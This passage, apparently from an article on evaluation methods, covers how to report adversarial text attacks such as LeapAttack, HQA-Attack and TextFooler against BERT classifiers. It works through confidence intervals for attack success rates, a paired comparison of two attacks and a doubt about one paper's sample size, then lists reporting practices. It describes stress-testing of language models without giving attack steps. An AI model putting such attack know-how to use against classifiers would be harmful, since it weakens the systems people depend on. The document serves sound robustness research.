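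p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.631 ± 1.96 √(0.631 × 0.369/484) = 0.631 ± 0.043

or 58.8% to 67.4%. This covers only the chance involved in choosing the texts. It doesn't cover a different BERT, prompt or synonym list, which can matter far more, as the comparisons above show.

HQA-Attack succeeded on 61.4% of the same dataset, about eight texts fewer than LeapAttack. Whether this difference is likely to be real depends on how many texts only one of the attacks succeeded on. If LeapAttack alone succeeded on 34 texts and HQA-Attack alone on 26, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 7 texts in HQA-Attack's favour to 23 in LeapAttack's. If the numbers were 9 and 1, the interval would run from about 2 to 14 texts in LeapAttack's favour, so the lead would probably be real. Both cases give the same totals, so readers need the results for each text to distinguish them.

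The number of texts also needs checking. Guo and colleagues state that they sampled 500 texts per dataset, but their success rates for BERT on IMDB match fractions with a denominator of 268. BERT usually labels about nine in ten IMDB reviews correctly, so they probably used about 300 reviews. For TextFooler's success rate of 75.0% with 1,000 queries, the smaller sample widens the margin of error from about 4.0 points to 5.2.

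### What to report

- Fix the limits on changed words and similarity before the test, apply them to every attack, and name the sentence encoder and formula. Publish the classifier's checkpoint or prompt and its accuracy on unchanged texts.
- Plot success against the query budget, counting failures at every point. For an attack like TextFooler, one long run is enough if the program records when each text first succeeds. PivotAttack divides its budget between stages, so it needs a new run for each budget.
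- Run all the attacks on the same texts and publish the result for each text, including the number of queries, the share of changed words and the similarity. List any texts left out and the reason.
- Give the number of texts attacked, the number of successes and a 95% interval. For attacks with random steps, add the variation between runs.
- Have readers label a random sample of the successes and some unchanged texts, and report the success rate before and after removing the texts whose correct label changed.
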